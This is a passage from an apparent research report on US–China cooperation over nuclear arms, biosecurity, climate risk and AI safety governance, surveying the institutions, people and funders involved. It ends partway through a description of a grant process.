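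Thomas DiNanno told the Senate in March that China had refused to discuss nuclear arms reductions (Report, *China refuses nuclear arms dialogue with US, says Thomas DiNanno*, 2026). In May, Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing and received a very positive response. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit (Davenport, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026).

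Officials had more success with informal meetings held alongside gatherings of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. One source said that Chinese officials had suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Senior Chinese officials denied this three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The United States, Britain and France have also proposed talks on better ways to detect very small nuclear tests.

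Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement contains no limits or practical steps. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Yet Trump said the same day that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 warheads if China halted its buildup. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, almost three times China's present number. Trump called such a cut "a hard thing" to do, so the old condition may still be an obstacle.

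### Launch notices, no first use and missile defence

The easiest proposal is for each country to warn the other before it tests a long-range missile, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead would land. China has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009. In September 2024 it also notified the United States and France before firing a missile from Hainan Island, but not Japan or the Philippines. A formal agreement between the United States and China would require such notice without revealing the size of either arsenal.

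China prefers to discuss a pledge by all five recognised nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons first against one another. It has made that pledge since 1964 and proposed a treaty in 2024. The United States declines, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on the American nuclear threat for protection against conventional attack. Americans also doubt that China's pledge would hold in a war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some experts have begun to question the pledge because of recent Chinese statements.

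Nobody can verify that a country intends to keep a promise of no first use, but some military practices fit that promise better than others. A country that stores its warheads separately from its missiles needs time to prepare a first strike, and other countries might notice the preparations. China appears to be moving towards the ability to launch when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any have landed. That is compatible with no first use but makes a false alarm more dangerous. For example, an American missile aimed at North Korea could appear on Chinese sensors as an attack on north-eastern China.

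Beijing also wants limits on missile defence, because defences threaten a small arsenal much more than a large one. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's 620 warheads, leaving 62. If American defences stopped half of those, 31 would get through. If better defences stopped 90 per cent, only about six would, and China would need to start with 3,100 warheads for 31 to get through. These percentages are invented, and no existing defence could stop 90 per cent of a large attack. But Chinese planners have to think about future defences, and SIPRI cites an estimate that Trump's planned Golden Dome system will cost $1.2 trillion.

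*Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (Zhao, 2022) proposed talks about accepting that each country can retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons. Zhao warned that nuclear competition would become much harder to contain if China went beyond a basic ability to retaliate and sought weapons for controlling escalation in a war. Opponents argue that openly accepting vulnerability would alarm American allies and encourage China to use conventional force. Washington could at least discuss the subject without accepting limits on its defences.

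### Why Beijing resists limits, and what each side misreads

Chinese officials cite the difference in size between the two countries' nuclear arsenals as their reason for refusing numerical limits. Equal limits at the American level would allow China to build thousands more warheads, and limits at present levels would make its inferiority permanent. Secrecy also protects a small force, because inspectors who counted China's missiles would learn where many of them were, which would help anyone planning to destroy them.

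Politics is a further obstacle. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, writes that Chinese officials want to stabilise the political relationship before taking on nuclear issues, while American officials want nuclear talks because the relationship is unstable. Beijing also fears that reducing the risk of nuclear war would make the United States more willing to start a conventional one. It can therefore see a hotline or an agreed rule against escalation, which Americans consider harmless, as a loss of deterrence.

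In Zhao's account, Americans see China's growing ambition but underestimate its growing fear. According to Semafor's summary of a 2026 essay by Zhao, Chinese leaders believe that apparent weakness has invited American pressure and that a larger arsenal will undermine American confidence. Americans respond to China's buildup with more weapons and plans for using them near China, and Beijing takes this as proof of hostility. Zhao adds that many top Chinese officials and experts don't know their own government's nuclear strategy, so Americans may learn little by asking them.

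Gerald Brown of the Council on Foreign Relations puts more weight on ambition, telling CNN that China's nuclear buildup is tied to its aims for Taiwan and that Beijing has used nuclear talks to seek concessions on it. Limits on American missile defence should slow the construction of Chinese silos if fear is the main cause of the buildup, but make little difference if ambition is. Satellite images could show whether construction slowed, but Washington would first have to offer such limits.

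### Biosecurity guidelines and DNA orders

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. A pathogen designed to spread and kill could kill far more people. The best-known joint work on preventing this is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code of conduct for scientists. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed the guidelines in July 2021 with scientists from about 20 countries. The guidelines built on a code that China and Pakistan had proposed in 2016.

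Under the ten principles, scientists should assess risks throughout a project, train students in biosecurity and consider how others could misuse their findings, and institutions should oversee risky work. The drafters agreed on them during a bitter dispute over the origin of COVID-19, partly because the principles contain no accusations and don't require access to a laboratory. The code is voluntary, and nobody has measured whether laboratories that adopt it have fewer accidents.

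Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a more direct safeguard. Companies make and ship DNA based on genetic sequences that customers send them. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, a specialist decides whether to fill the order. Many of the largest companies do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. One member, GenScript, has large operations in China.

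Neither country has had a general law that requires every company selling synthetic DNA to screen orders. In 2024, the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers of certain listed equipment and biological materials to register them, but it doesn't set out a screening procedure for companies that make DNA.

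Voluntary screening has large gaps. In a test organised with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. A terrorist needs only one careless supplier, so strict rules in one country achieve little if a company in the other fills the order. The two governments could agree on a list of sequences to check and a way for companies to warn each other about customers they have refused. They could also repeat the test every year on suppliers in both countries and publish the number that failed, without revealing how the orders were disguised.

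### Treaties without inspectors or without America

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The convention has a permanent staff of about four. Countries are supposed to report on their relevant laboratories each year, but many do not.

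Biological weapons are harder to inspect than nuclear ones because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small culture can quickly grow into a large stock. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software might spot suspicious purchases or publications, but it can't examine a sample in a laboratory that inspectors aren't allowed to enter. Researchers still need to find out what evidence distinguishes vaccine work from weapons work, and whether inspectors could collect it without learning commercial secrets.

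The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 covers preparation for outbreaks of any cause. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. China supported it. The United States had left the negotiations after Trump ordered it out of the WHO on his first day back in office, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

Under the agreement, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as donations. Countries left the details to an annex, which they must adopt before anyone can sign. The agreement does not let the WHO order lockdowns or enter a laboratory. The United States, which has some of the largest vaccine makers, is not taking part, and American health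 officials have lost one of their regular channels to China.

### What the dispute over COVID-19 did

Cooperation between American and Chinese disease experts shrank before the COVID-19 pandemic. After the 2003 SARS epidemic exposed gaps in China's public health system, Beijing became more open to foreign partners. American doctors helped China expand HIV treatment, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gained access to large amounts of research data, according to CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*. But between 2017 and early 2020, the CDC cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14.

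A Chinese scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, let an Australian colleague publish the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, which allowed companies to start designing vaccines within days. The next day, officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". When an international team came to Wuhan in early 2021, China declined to give it the raw data on 174 early patients. China later rejected a WHO plan that included laboratory audits. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said it still couldn't determine the virus's origin because China had not supplied hundreds of early viral sequences, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about laboratory safety.

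Trump and other American politicians had demanded that China pay for the damage, so any new data could strengthen a claim against it. The dispute also led the United States to restrict sharing. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped researchers in China from using its restricted-access databases, and a month later Trump ended federal funding for dangerous pathogen research there.

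Chinese and American scientists still publish together on influenza and other infections. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their science agreement for five years but limited it to basic research. Neither the joint research nor the agreement guarantees a quick and honest report of the first cases in a new outbreak, which is what other countries would need most. A government might report sooner if others promised not to use the report to demand compensation, but that promise would also protect a government whose laboratory had been careless. Lawyers could study how air accident investigators, who separate finding causes from assigning blame, handle the same problem.

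### How Britain and China analysed climate risk

Between 2013 and 2021, British and Chinese experts jointly assessed the risks of climate change with support from both governments. Chatham House's *The UK–China Cooperation on Climate Change Risk Assessment programme* describes three phases:

1. From 2013 to 2015, experts from Britain, China, India and the United States held workshops in each country. They wrote a risk assessment using methods from fields such as national security and financial stability.
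2. From 2015 to 2018, the two governments' expert climate committees worked under a formal agreement to develop indicators for tracking the risks.
3. From 2019 to 2021, Chatham House, a think tank in London, coordinated work on putting those indicators to use in government.

The experts divided the subject into three categories of risk, which kept them from arguing about causes and consequences at the same time. The last column below applies the categories to engineered pathogens as an example.

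| Category | For climate change | For an engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions risks | Future path of global emissions | How many people can get the necessary tools and skills |
| Direct risks | Heat, drought and rising seas | Infections and deaths |
| Indirect risks | Failed harvests that lead to migration or conflict | Closed borders, food shortages and accusations between governments |

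Experts could work through the second and third pathogen categories much as they did for climate. The first carries a risk that emissions forecasts do not, because publishing a detailed account of what stops amateurs from making a pathogen could help someone make one. A joint team could publish broad trends and leave each government to analyse the sensitive details alone.

Shenzhen's government published China's first legislation specifically on climate risk in July 2021, after the programme had submitted recommendations and consulted widely. The programme's 2021 assessment circulated before that year's UN climate conference and led to workshops for G20 governments. This account comes from the think tank that coordinated the programme's last phase, and Shenzhen, a coastal city exposed to typhoons, had its own reasons to act. Still, the programme had a formal link to government advisers and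 made specific recommendations, so the claim that it influenced policy is more credible than similar claims about most unofficial dialogues.

The programme also finished its work while Britain and China were in dispute over Hong Kong and Britain's ban on Huawei equipment. US climate talks with China were more fragile. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

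### Which cooperation survived

The table compares six arrangements. The ratings are judgements. "Leaders' backing" means support from a president, not just from a ministry or university.

| Cooperation | Technical depth | Secrecy | Leaders' backing | What happened under political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official nuclear talks | Low | High | Yes, in 2023 | Stopped after one round, with informal contact in 2026 |
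| Unofficial nuclear talks | Medium | High | No | Stopped in 2019, resumed in 2024 |
| American disease experts in China | High | Low at first | Weak after 2017 | Shrank, and sharing of key data failed |
| Tianjin guidelines | Medium | Low | No | Completed |
| US–China climate talks | Medium | Low | Yes, under Biden | Suspended for three months |
| UK–China climate programme | High | Low | No | Completed |

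The technical depth of cooperation explains little about how long it lasts, though depth may make cooperation more useful. The CDC's work in China was among the deepest cooperation the two countries had, and much of it ended, while the Tianjin guidelines required no shared laboratories and survived.

Low secrecy is a better explanation for success, since both projects that finished dealt with subjects their participants could discuss openly. But secrecy can change, as it did when Beijing began guarding viral sequences, previously ordinary scientific data, once they became possible evidence of fault.

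Leaders' backing can restart official talks, as it did for climate in 2022. CSIS finds that leaders' decisions made possible US–China cooperation on Ebola and American–Soviet cooperation during the Cold War. For cooperation on HIV, it credits senior officials, including the two countries' health ministers. In all these cases, cooperation also served each side's national interest. But a later quarrel can still halt talks that leaders have backed. Biden and Xi endorsed more nuclear talks in November 2023, and China stopped them eight months later.

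Beijing's use of talks as leverage may explain the difference better than any of these. Beijing showed its anger over Taiwan by suspending nuclear and climate talks that Washington visibly wanted. Stopping a small project among scientists would have punished hardly anyone. The unofficial nuclear talks partly fit this pattern, since an organisation can replace a lost grant more easily than it can change Beijing's position on Taiwan. Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024) reports that these talks stopped when the first Trump administration withdrew funding and resumed in March 2024.

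Three kinds of risk are too few to establish any of this firmly. Suppose each explanation is unrelated to whether cooperation survives and has a one-in-two chance of fitting any one case. Each would then have a one-in-eight chance of fitting all three cases, and the chance that at least one of three such explanations would do so is 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33 per cent. Splitting the cases into six arrangements helps only a little, because the same governments and quarrels affected several of them. The climate programme involved Britain, which matters less to Beijing than the United States does. CSIS chose its historical cases because the rivals had cooperated, so those cases can't show whether failed efforts also had leaders' backing.

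A historian could get better evidence from the dozens of agreements that American and Chinese agencies have signed under the two countries' 1979 science agreement, on subjects from earthquakes to nuclear safety. Recording which ones stopped after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, the aircraft collision of 2001 and Pelosi's visit would give many more cases exposed to the same shocks. The historian would have to rate each agreement's secrecy and official support before checking whether it survived, so that the outcome did not influence the ratings.

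## Who does the research and how the field is organised

Much of the research on US–China coordination comes from a small group of organisations in Washington, Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai. Between them, they study Chinese policy, design agreements, hold dialogues, do technical safety work and advise governments, and most do more than one of these.

Older reading lists often begin with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe wrote his research agenda. The institute closed in 2024, after its AI governance programme had become a separate British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's former staff and fellows now work across the field. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, traces the careers of five of them. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind,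 Helen Toner to CSET, and Jade Leung to OpenAI and then Britain's AI Security Institute. Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, and Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum. Li chose these careers to show how connected the field is, so they don't indicate how many people entered it by other routes.

### Reading Chinese policy

CSET, at Georgetown University in Washington, has employed data scientists and China specialists since it opened in 2019, and it translates Chinese policy documents. Helen Toner, then CSET's new interim executive director, said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that RAND and the think tank CSIS had since adopted parts of this approach. RAND, based in California, does much of its work for the US government. Its *Full Stack* (2025) examines Chinese state support for AI, from chips to applications. The researchers expected China to remain at least a close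 second to the United States, despite waste such as inefficient allocation of AI chips.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also in Washington, relies more on interviews. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to explain one new organisation. GovAI's researchers also study how Americans see China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down.

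Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI translates Chinese articles and reports that most foreign researchers would otherwise miss. It had reached issue 351 by 2026. Readers who can afford to pay support the work, but everyone receives the same issues. Readers also vote on some of what gets translated, so a dull but important technical standard may wait longer than a dispute between well-known companies.

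Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, publishes a newsletter and an annual survey of Chinese safety work, whose 2026 edition appeared in July. The event notice *AI Governance in Singapore* describes Tse as an adviser to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). These ties give Concordia AI access to companies and officials, but also a reason to soften its criticism of them. It did, however, report that most of the developers it examined had not published risk evaluations.

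Some groups study Chinese policy to support a particular proposal. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence that might encourage supporters of an international agreement, including a 2023 speech by China's ambassador to the UN Security Council. Such a collection can show that Chinese officials are interested in governing AI, but not how strong that interest is compared with their wish for faster development.

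### Designing agreements and bringing experts together

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) at the University of Oxford published Harack and Trager's report on verification. Robert Trager, its co-director, also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Public Roundtable on AI Governance in China*. RAND and MIRI are the other main producers of detailed work on verification and treaties. IAPS, an American think tank, works on smaller steps, such as identifying safe topics for unofficial talks and designing an incident dialogue.

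The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) has also started a programme to help diplomats who deal with AI. According to its *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*, these diplomats have fewer experienced colleagues, informal contacts and established meeting places than those who work on nuclear security, climate or trade. The programme offers private round tables and briefings, and tries to preserve officials' knowledge when they move to other jobs.

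The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, designs proposals and brings together the people who might adopt them. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which held a fifth meeting in London after the one in Shanghai. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that the forum began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and was independent by May 2025. Saad Siddiqui, one of the forum's researchers, led the comparison of American and Chinese policy documents and co-wrote the study of which technical subjects rivals could work on together.

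In March 2026 Heide and Siddiqui visited the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Chinese government researchers joined the meeting (I-AIIG (2026)). Four days later the forum's staff compared Chinese and foreign rules for frontier AI at Fudan University in Shanghai. Siddiqui told an interviewer there that verification had become a key issue while enthusiasm for AI safety summits had fallen.

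Tsinghua is the usual Chinese partner for such meetings. Its security centre, CISS, led by Fu Ying, has held twelve rounds of military AI talks with Brookings, involving nearly 40 experts. The two sides last updated their glossary in January 2026. Tsinghua's I-AIIG, led by Xue Lan, studies regulation and makes recommendations to the Chinese government. Andrew Yao runs Tsinghua's College of AI and helps to convene the International Dialogues. Singer and colleagues describe university professors as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Xue, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

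### Technical work in China and across the border

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, tests models and wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, does similar work for the city of Beijing. In spring 2026 it released a tool for checking the security of the agent OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of MIIT, tests for a wider range of problems. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) notes that its "Fangsheng" platform checks for gender bias, violent content and threats to "public order and morality". A good score from CAICT does not necessarily mean that a model poses little catastrophic risk.

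Concordia AI has its own platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

Joint technical work is harder to arrange than a dialogue because it needs models, computers and sometimes dangerous test questions. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. More often, Chinese and Western researchers write papers together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has 29 authors, including Tse and Trager. Such a paper can give both sides a shared list of unsolved problems, but not practice in running each other's tests.

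### Why China's safety institute is a network

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 as new government bodies. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in Paris in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT among the founding members. The comparison below follows Singer and colleagues' account as of June 2025.

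| | Britain's AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Government body | Network of universities, laboratories and government think tanks |
| Resources | £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff | No staff, research team or budget of its own that outsiders could identify |
| Main work | Tests models, does research and works with foreign institutes | Represents China abroad and advises the government |
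| Who tests models | Its own staff | Some members, under their own names |

In 2024 several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national institute. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. A network let the government avoid choosing among them and join international discussions without giving any new body the power to hold back Chinese developers.

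Tsinghua University is at the centre of CnAISDA, whose telephone number and address are both there. The association's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying has said the association had government support, but it is unclear which ministry gave it. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to have a part in international discussions, though they believe the experts who built it are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

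An American office that wanted to run the same pathogen test as a Chinese office could ask CnAISDA for an introduction, but a member such as CAICT would have to do the testing. The arrangement lets foreigners meet several of the leading Chinese groups through a single contact. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

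Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO, the new world AI organisation, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That is plausible for diplomacy, since WAICO has member governments and a secretariat, but less likely for technical exchanges, because it has no laboratories. CnAISDA's experts were still meeting foreign researchers in March 2026, when they joined the Safe AI Forum's visit to Tsinghua.

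### Singapore and Hong Kong as meeting places

Singapore's government is on good terms with both countries and has its own technical staff. The research priorities from its April 2025 conference had 88 signatories from 11 countries. *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Tse, covers Singapore's role in connecting Chinese and Western researchers. Americans who can't easily visit a Chinese laboratory can still meet its staff in Singapore.

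Hong Kong is less developed as a meeting place for this subject. A 2025 panel there discussed whether language models could change policy and diplomacy, with speakers from Anthropic and the City University of Hong Kong. Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab moderated it, according to the lab's *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*. People can make contacts at a public panel, but they can't compare sensitive evidence. Hong Kong's universities have strong ties to both sides, but the city is under Beijing's authority, so it can't offer the neutral ground that Singapore does.

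Shanghai also attracts foreign researchers each July for the World AI Conference (WAIC). *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) combines observations from three analysts who attended and a fourth researcher. Visitors can question developers directly, but the Chinese government hosts the conference and has its own message to present.

### How research reaches officials

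The Oxford China Policy Lab studies ways to reduce global risks from US–China competition. Blomquist, its co-founder and director, is a former American diplomat in China and a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. In September 2025 the lab said its staff had briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders over the previous year. It has also argued in evidence to a British parliamentary committee that Britain's approach to AI gives the country influence in science.

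Researchers can do more by joining a government than by briefing one. Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's institute. Saif Khan wrote about semiconductors at CSET, then worked at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, where he helped build the export controls. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* reports that he has since left government and started a think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, whose first major study recommends tighter controls on chipmaking tools. In Washington, research on China's AI industry has helped officials restrict that industry at least as much as it has helped them cooperate with China.

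In China Focus, Li argues that the Americans who attend unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI mostly belong to separate professional worlds. Li's example is that nobody is responsible for passing the definitions in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary to the American institute that sets technical standards. Li proposes naming a contact person for that institute and another for China's TC260. The division isn't complete, though. RAND has published work on verification and engagement as well as on Chinese industrial policy, and Kyle Chan, *Full Stack*'s first author, is now at Brookings, where he has suggested how an incident channel should work.

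Chinese institutes are closer to their government. CAICT and another CnAISDA member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, both come under MIIT. This gives them a direct route to a minister but adds to foreign doubts about their independence. Chinese researchers could have similar doubts about RAND, or about anyone who expects to work in the next American administration. Publishing methods and data would help both sides, because others could check the work whatever the author's motives.

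### The same few people

Several people hold posts in more than one of these organisations. The table uses the sources already named for Trager and Blomquist and three public profiles: Just Security's *Scott Singer*, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Some of the posts may have since ended.

| Person | Carnegie | Oxford China Policy Lab | AIGI | GovAI | Concordia AI |
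|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Singer | Fellow | Co-founder and director | Affiliate | | |
| Kayla Blomquist | | Co-founder and director | | Former fellow | |
| Robert Trager | | | Co-director | International governance lead | |
| Brian Tse | | | | Policy affiliate | Founder and head |
| Kwan Yee Ng | | | Research affiliate | | Senior programme manager |

Five people are thus enough to connect all five organisations, and they also do several kinds of work. Singer writes about Chinese policy and was lead writer of a report on frontier AI for California's governor. Ng manages Concordia AI's part in unofficial dialogues and has helped write the International AI Safety Report. Similarly, in China, Xiao Qian has senior posts at both CISS and I-AIIG, and Zeng directs the Beijing institute, helped build CnAISDA and co-leads the World Internet Conference's safety reports.

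This arrangement lets researchers respond quickly to events. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest reviewed the Chinese institutions that resembled AI safety institutes. When CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, they already knew most of its members, and four months later they published a full account of it with Singer. Someone new to the subject would have needed those four months just to find people to interview.

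It also makes errors easy to repeat. Carnegie, IAPS and China Focus describe CnAISDA in similar terms, but these are not three separate confirmations, because IAPS links to the Carnegie paper, which an IAPS researcher co-wrote, and China Focus cites it. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, is a more independent check because it looked at the association's website and the Paris summit's own listings, but it found few details.

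Personal access to officials can mislead even careful researchers. Suppose 30 per cent of the relevant Chinese officials favour cooperation on AI safety, and they are four times as likely as the others to meet foreign visitors. About 63 per cent of the officials visitors meet will then favour it (0.3 × 4 ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7)). More meetings with the same kind of people would not correct the error. Researchers can reduce it by reading documents that officials wrote for a Chinese audience and by seeking out people who have no interest in foreign contacts.

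According to China Focus, these personal ties make cooperation hard to destroy, because people can continue through another organisation if one channel closes. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute supports this, since its former researchers carried on elsewhere. But the ties would offer less protection if Beijing told its experts to stop meeting Americans, or Washington made such meetings legally risky, because all five organisations in the table would lose access at once.

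### Where few people work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *China AI Governance* describes research on China's AI industry and governance as scarce, and work that turns it into practical proposals as scarcer still. Even Concordia AI's newsletter, one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI safety, has few named writers. Of the twelve posts it published between 22 May and 29 October 2026, eight named an author. Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight, and Erik Lindblad, the only other named author, worked on five. Colleagues probably contributed without a byline, but the newsletter would still have trouble keeping up if one or two people left.

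Some organisations also depend on people with several other commitments. Tech Policy Press' *Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung* describes a fellow of the Oxford China Policy Lab who is also studying for a master's degree, has posts at two other research groups and works on a project with the OECD. One fellow doesn't show how the whole lab operates, but a list of fellows can make an organisation look as if it has more working time available than it does.

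Few Chinese researchers work on the design of verification. The best-known plans come from MIRI, RAND and AIGI, which are all American or British. Chinese engineers would need to take the equipment apart and look for hidden flaws before their government could trust it. Chinese experts on chips and encryption could do this work, but the Chinese institutes best known abroad concentrate on policy and on testing models. A Chinese team that published its own design, or a detailed attack on a Western one, would fill one of the largest gaps in the field.

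Khan told ChinaTalk that AI companies and foundations are hiring much of the available talent, and that daily news about chips and models leaves think tanks less time for questions a few years away. This probably hurts coordination research more than most other research, since a researcher may need years to learn Chinese, understand the technology and win the trust of officials.

Small organisations can also become inactive without announcing it. Concordia AI, GovAI, CISS and Zeng's group all published in the autumn of 2026. Carnegie, AIGI, IAPS, the Safe AI Forum, ChinAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were active earlier in the year, and CSET and RAND are large enough that their closure would be news. The evidence of what the Oxford China Policy Lab and CnAISDA were doing by the end of 2026 is weak, because the Oxford lab's account of its briefings dates from September 2025 and CnAISDA's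 meeting with the Safe AI Forum took place in March 2026.

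## Funding, training and supervision, and the legal limits on joint work

A small research group can become inactive only because a grant ends. Private foundations fund much of the Western work on US–China coordination, and the same few donors support several of the best-known groups.

### Who pays

The Oxford China Policy Lab has received money from two of these donors, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. The institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) records a $252,000 grant for general support. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The table combines these grants with others to groups that work on China or on international agreements.

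| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | December 2023 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | Oxford China Policy Lab | $219,000, then $719,000 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | 2024 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | IAPS | $183,000, then $572,000 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | GovAI | $756,000 | 2025 |
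| Tallinn, through SFF | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Carnegie Endowment | $443,732 over two years | April 2025 |
| Ford Foundation | Carnegie Endowment | $1,744,950 over six years | May 2020, increased in June 2023 |

Most of these groups also work on other subjects, so the amounts overstate what donors spend on US–China coordination. The four groups in the table that Tallinn supported in 2025 received about 7 per cent of that year's $34.33 million round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 per cent of the round went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity.

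Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes a 2025 grant to the Carnegie Endowment for research on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, who supports limited cooperation. The grant was about a quarter smaller than Open Philanthropy's earlier two-year grant of $597,717 for Sheehan's work. According to Good Ventures, the same donor also gave the Carnegie Endowment $613,380 over three years to study Chinese and Indian views of biosecurity.

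The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, supports older kinds of China research and dialogue. Its grant listing *University of California, San Diego* shows renewed support for the university's China centre, which builds open databases on Chinese politics. It also shows a 24-month "final grant", made in September 2025, for the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, an unofficial security forum. The forum will need another donor by late 2027.

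Longview Philanthropy, like Founders Pledge, advises wealthy people on what to support, and both can also receive money from other donors. Tallinn's 2024 round included $522,000 for Longview itself, and in 2025 Founders Pledge received $565,000 on behalf of a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Barnes, in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, also invites donors to give to Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. When money passes through several organisations, outsiders find it harder to learn who originally paid for a project.

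### How a grant reaches a project

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes an unusually open way of choosing projects:

1. A group applies and asks for a Speculation Grant, a smaller early award that guarantees consideration in the main round. The Oxford lab received $100,000 this way.
2. Twelve recommenders estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation, and revise their estimates after discussing them.
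3. Tallinn decides how far to rely on each recommender. Software combines these judgements into suggested grants, which he can adjust.
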